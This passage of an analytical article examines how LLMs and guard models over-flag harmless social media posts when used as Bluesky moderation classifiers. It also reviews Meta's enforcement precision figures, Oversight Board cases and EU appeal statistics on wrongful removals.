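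Posts without a label are an even less reliable guide to what Bluesky allows. Annotators found 27 harmful posts in the random set, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, all automatically. It had labelled none of the 17 that needed a label outside the automated categories. Moderators generally see only posts that someone reports or a system flags, and half of all "rude" labels in 2025 were applied more than eight days after the post. A platform therefore can't get reliable examples of permitted teasing just by collecting posts its moderators didn't act on.

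### Adding detail to the written policy

Majumdar and colleagues gave the models Bluesky's policy at four levels of detail. The shortest version had one sentence for each label (242 words). The other three added Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), a set of details on each label (1,198 words), or both. The guidelines explain the purpose of the rules and list some protected kinds of speech.

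With only the one-sentence definitions, the models flagged far more of the random posts than the annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the share they flagged, with a drop in every model, and raised F1 by up to 25%. The guidelines alone also reduced flagging in every model except Gemma 3 and one of the Mistral models.

The details both state what is allowed and define what is prohibited, so this is not proof that stating what is allowed reduces over-flagging. For sexual and graphic material, they mostly specify what the prohibition covers. Under "graphic", for instance, they refer to substantial amounts of blood and to wounds that are actively bleeding, so a photo of a scraped knee presumably falls outside the rule. Narrowing the prohibition in this way may reduce flags even if the policy never mentions anything permitted.

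For the three kinds of offensive speech, the details consist almost entirely of permissions. The note on rudeness allows crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement and doesn't attack a person or group. The note on threats excludes hyperbole and dark humour, and the one on intolerance distinguishes hate speech from satire and harsh criticism of ideas. Counting the harmless posts that each model labelled "rude" with and without these notes would nearly test the effect of permissions, but Majumdar and colleagues do not publish that count. They report that "rude" was one of the two labels that changed most as the policy became more detailed, which is consistent with an effect of the permissions but doesn't show its size or direction.

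The gain in F1 could also come from a threshold shift. Recall for each version of the policy would help to rule this out, but the published results do not include it.

Two features of the prompts limit the comparison further. Bluesky does not publish its internal rules for moderators, so the researchers used other public documents to write the details, with help from Claude Sonnet. Every prompt also included a statement that content allowed on the platform might still need a label. This is true on Bluesky, where a label may simply warn viewers, but the statement might lead a model to give the permissions less weight.

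Some models seem to rely on the permissions more than others. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma was more likely to quote the definition of rudeness, and Qwen was more likely to quote the permissions. One such post directed a string of crude insults at a politician. Qwen allowed it as harsh political commentary and cited the permission for figures of speech, although that permission does not cover attacks on a specific person. A permission can therefore lead a model to allow posts that its wording excludes.

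People found these cases difficult too. When two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen, they preferred the same verdict for only 40% of the posts that one model had labelled rude and the other safe.

### Past decisions instead of detailed rules

An operator could also show a model moderators' past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues kept the one-sentence definitions in the prompt but replaced the guidelines and details with ten example posts for each of the nine labels and ten safe posts. In the most successful version, the examples for each label were typical cases, chosen because their embeddings were closest to the label's average.

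The table compares these typical examples with the full written policy. The counts and false positive rates are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 988 random posts, 24 of them harmful.

| Model and guidance | Random: harmful posts caught (of 24) | Random: harmless posts flagged (of 964) | Near-moderated: false positive rate | Near-moderated: harmful posts missed |
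|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, policy | 16 | 13 | 11% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, examples | 16 | 14 | 11% | 12% |
| Gemma 4, policy | 16 | 22 | 15% | 12% |
| Gemma 4, examples | 22 | 48 | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, policy | 14 | 31 | 18% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, examples | 21 | 56 | 29% | 5% |

The total of 24 is three fewer than the 27 harmful posts that annotators found. *ModerationBench* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which describes the data, mentions video posts, but the models received only text and images, so the researchers probably left a dozen video posts out of the test.

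Gemini did almost equally well with either kind of guidance, with an F1 of 0.60 under the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Gemma was much stricter with examples than under the policy. It caught six more harmful posts in the random sample, which raised its recall from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The sample contained so few harmful posts that Gemma's true recall under the policy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.82.

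The near-moderated set is a better basis for judging recall because it contains about 340 harmful posts. Gemma and GPT-5.6 became stricter on this set too, missing fewer harmful posts and flagging more harmless ones. The examples therefore probably lowered both models' thresholds for flagging. They may also have helped the models distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones, but these figures alone aren't enough to tell.

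However, the prompts with examples left out the guidelines and the exceptions, so the test does not isolate the effect of the examples. If a model flagged more, the reason may be that it was not told what was permitted, rather than that the examples made it stricter. Typical examples improved F1 for most models compared with the one-sentence definitions alone. Nobody tested the examples together with the full policy, a combination closer to what OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard recommends.

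Gemma also had more chances to wrongly flag harmless posts. A hundred examples, many with images, did not fit into the memory available for the models the researchers ran themselves, so they asked these models three separate questions about each post, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content. They counted the post as flagged if any answer was yes. If each question wrongly flagged 2% of harmless posts and the errors were independent, the three together would wrongly flag almost 6%. The researchers describe this method only for the models they ran themselves, so they may have tested Gemini and GPT-5.6 differently.

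In the moderated set, Gemma passed 27 posts under the written policy but flagged them when given examples. Annotators had judged 22 of these harmless. They contained mild profanity and insults, such as "Performative horseshit", or comments about politics and gender identity. The examples improved Gemma's verdicts on the other five, which included a political post containing slurs.

Even the best result would mean many mistakes on a platform of Bluesky's size. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. Gemini wrongly flagged 1.3% of randomly sampled harmless posts under the written policy. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 posts a day, and 45% of its flags would be mistakes.

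### Why similar cases caused the most over-flagging

The researchers also tried having a program retrieve examples similar to each post, and these produced the most false positives. Averaged over ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar ones.

The mix of examples probably explains this. Suppose someone writes "Your sourdough is a crime against flour" under a friend's photo. The program finds ten posts labelled "rude", probably including other jabs at people's cooking, and ten for each of the other labels. It also finds the ten most similar safe posts, but only from the accounts of verified organisations, so the closest match might be a museum's post about the history of bread. The joke resembles the rude examples far more than the permitted ones, which makes the model likely to label it rude.

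The prompt contained very few examples of permitted posts that were close to the boundary, such as friendly teasing or swearing at a broken printer. For models that answered three separate questions, the examples for the question about hostile content included three violations for every safe post. Retrieving examples similar to the post being classified made this worse, because a harmless post was then shown alongside the violations that most resembled it. Typical examples with the same proportions of labels caused fewer false alarms, as would be expected if models judge a post by its similarity to the examples.

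Doubtful labels probably contributed too. The examples came from Bluesky's own decisions, and annotators who saw the posts in isolation rejected almost half of the "rude" labels. In a typical set of ten "rude" examples, about five might therefore look harmless without the thread. A model shown those examples without the thread could then classify ordinary banter as breaking the rule.

Harmless posts that models flagged as "rude" made up 43% of all false positives across the three kinds of examples. Their number rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Their share rose only from about 40% to about 45%, because the total number of false positives also roughly doubled, though Majumdar and colleagues describe the share as growing sharply. Retrieving similar examples also increased over-flagging in other categories. For example, Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 30 random posts as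 sexual with typical examples and 176 with similar ones. The researchers suggest that the examples led models to match superficial features of the words or images.

These results show that retrieval can fail when a platform has many recorded violations, some of them disputed, and takes its permitted examples from accounts that rarely joke or argue. A fairer test would retrieve harmless replies whose full threads annotators had read, and would vary how many it retrieved.

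### Guard models on everyday posts

Majumdar and colleagues also compared two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, with general-purpose models from the same companies. The false positive rates in the first column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and policy | Random: false positive rate | Random: recall | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 11% | 42% | 15% |
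| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 6% | 50% | 4% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 5% | 83% | 2% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 33% | 96% | 7% |
| Mistral Small, Bluesky's policy | 8% | 88% | 2% |

Llama Guard flagged 15% of the posts by verified organisations when it used its own categories. The annotators had judged all of these posts harmless. News and health organisations often write about violence and disease, so the model may have flagged the posts because of their topics.

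The written policy helped Llama Guard. Its false positive rate on random posts fell by about 40% and its recall rose slightly, and a threshold shift alone could not have caused both changes. It still did much worse than Llama 4. In the sets with more harmful material, it often let targeted insults through even though the policy defined them as rude.

Shieldstral is supposed to accept any policy. It caught nearly every harmful post but also flagged a third of the harmless ones. This may be partly because the researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one for every type of harm, and counted the post as flagged if any score reached 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts and the errors were independent, the ten together would flag about a third. An operator could set a higher threshold, but the study does not report how that would affect recall. Shieldstral also has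 only 3 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for the Mistral model in the comparison.

### The price of long example prompts

Examples made the prompts much longer, especially because many Bluesky posts include images. Labelling the whole collection of about 4,000 posts cost the following amounts:

| Guidance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definitions | $26 | $17 |
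| Full written policy | $41 | $63 |
| Typical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Similar examples | $494 | $2,553 |

GPT-5.6 cost about 50 cents per post with typical examples and less than 2 cents under the written policy. Gemma, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, processed about 10 image-and-text posts per minute with typical examples and about 49 under the full policy.

Examples retrieved for their similarity to each post are the slowest option because they change every time. A computer can process a fixed policy or a fixed set of examples once and reuse part of the work, but it has to process newly retrieved examples from the beginning. A forum that moderates only text would pay much less than these prices. Even so, examples need to reduce errors noticeably to justify their cost, because a sentence that permits teasing adds almost nothing to the cost of a prompt.

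### Meta's figures on its own mistakes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published more about wrongful removals since January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since those efforts began. Meta then began publishing worldwide precision, which was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the most recent figures, for the end of the first half of 2026, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

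About one in eleven of the items Meta acted against on Facebook had broken no rule. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that such figures come from reviewers labeling a sample of these items, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. The measure covers most enforcement actions.

The same mistakes are far rarer when measured as a share of everything people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Because nearly all content is harmless, this is close to a false positive rate. The number of posts affected is still large. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Later that year, a software bug briefly more than doubled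 the number.

None of these figures gives an error rate for jokes or reclaimed slurs. Suppose one item in 5,000 is a harmless joke containing a slur, and a platform removes half of these jokes. Those mistakes would make up 0.01% of all content, well within Meta's 0.1%.

Overall precision is also a poor measure of errors on offensive speech, because such speech makes up a small part of what Meta removes. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Nearly 11 million were for spam, which is usually much easier to judge than an insult. Only 923,388, or 4%, were for hateful conduct, and software made about half of those removals. If precision for hateful conduct dropped from 91% to 50% and everything else stayed the same, overall precision would fall by less than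 two percentage points.

The Oversight Board (2026), an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, has pressed the company to compare accuracy across languages and regions. Without this comparison, good results in English could hide much worse ones in a language for which Meta has fewer moderators.

The figures also do not show that Meta's systems have become better at understanding speech. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender and decided to remove minor violations automatically less often. The first change permits some posts that were previously prohibited, and the second resembles raising the threshold for removal. Both can reduce mistaken removals while leaving more abuse online, and precision does not measure the abuse that Meta leaves up.

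Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the systems and the people reviewed comparable material, the systems were better at telling solicitation from permitted content. The result may not extend to teasing, which often depends on who is speaking to whom, whereas an offer of paid sex is usually recognisable from the text or image.

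### Written permissions in practice

Meta's rules on hateful conduct permit much of the speech that classifiers tend to misread. People may use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way if their intention is clear. Satire may include otherwise prohibited elements if it does so to mock or criticise them. Decisions by the Oversight Board show how such permissions can fail in practice.

In one case, a user in the United States posted a comment with a version of a meme in which a sweating cartoon character has to choose between two buttons. The character had a Turkish flag for a face. One button was labeled with a denial of the Armenian genocide, and the other with a claim that the victims had deserved it. Meta removed the comment as hate speech. The Oversight Board overturned the removal, and a majority found that the comment fell under the exception for content that condemns hatred. Meta's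 public rules did not then include its exception for satire, and the Board asked the company to add it.

*Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes another case, in which Meta removed an Instagram post that showed Arabic insults for gay and effeminate men. The caption explained that the aim was to reclaim the words, and the Board overturned the removal. Meta's rules already allowed slurs to be used this way, so the post was removed because a person or an automated system failed to apply an existing rule, not because a rule or information about intent was missing.

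Posts that the rules on offensive speech permit may also be removed under other rules. In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta had removed an invented exchange that showed Musk reacting to an offensive post, citing its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. Meta made the same kind of mistake with a cartoon that criticised the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women. It reversed both decisions after the Board drew attention to the posts. A classifier that matches names or symbols associated with a banned group could easily flag a post that ridicules the group, but it is unclear from the summaries whether software caused these errors.

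The Oversight Board also finds cases where Meta wrongly left posts up. In early 2026 it overturned Meta's decisions to keep two posts that used emojis to express hatred. It recommended that Meta check the training data for its automated systems and add examples of such posts. This could help the software recognise coded abuse. But unless Meta also added harmless posts with the same emojis, the software might learn to treat the emojis themselves as abusive, as other classifiers have done with individual words.

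These cases show that a particular kind of error happens, but not how often. The Board had received over a million appeals by 2024 and decides only a small selection. Its short decisions on the Musk post and the Taliban cartoon belong to a series that covers only cases in which Meta has already admitted a mistake.

### What appeals reveal

The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU the right to challenge a platform's decision about their content or account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

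It would be wrong to conclude that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and someone who posted an obvious scam is probably less likely to do so than someone who lost a harmless joke. The reversal rate also depends on how many wronged users bother to complain. Two imaginary platforms can have identical appeal figures and very different error rates:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
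|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 60 | 300 |
| Wrongly removed, appealed and restored | 30 | 30 |
| Correctly removed, appealed and not restored | 70 | 70 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 6% | 30% |

Half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal on Platform A, but only a tenth do on Platform B. Members of a group that uses a reclaimed slur may also appeal rarely, like users of Platform B, if repeated removals have convinced them that appealing is pointless. The people most affected by over-flagging would then account for relatively few successful appeals.

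The platform's second decision can also be wrong. A reviewer who misreads the rules in the same way will reject a justified appeal, and that mistake never appears in the figures. But not every restored post had been removed by mistake. According to the page on hateful conduct in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also restores content when circumstances change, finds some mistakes without an appeal, and allows no appeal where there are extreme safety concerns. The European total combines decisions about accounts and every kind of violation, so it doesn't isolate offensive speech.

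Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These cases are even less typical than internal appeals, because they come from users who were willing to take a further step.

Some reversals on appeal involve no judgement of the content. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platforms in more than three quarters of its early decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure includes cases in which the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not send the disputed content.

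A reversal may also mean that a platform was too lenient. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. These figures, too, come only from posts that somebody disputed, so they can't show whether platforms remove too much or too little overall.

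To measure over-flagging directly, a platform would have to draw random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up, show reviewers the surrounding conversation, and record which posts were jokes, quotations or in-group speech. Meta already samples its removals to calculate precision. If it published those results separately for satire and for slurs that people use about themselves, outsiders could see how often it removes posts that its written rules allow.
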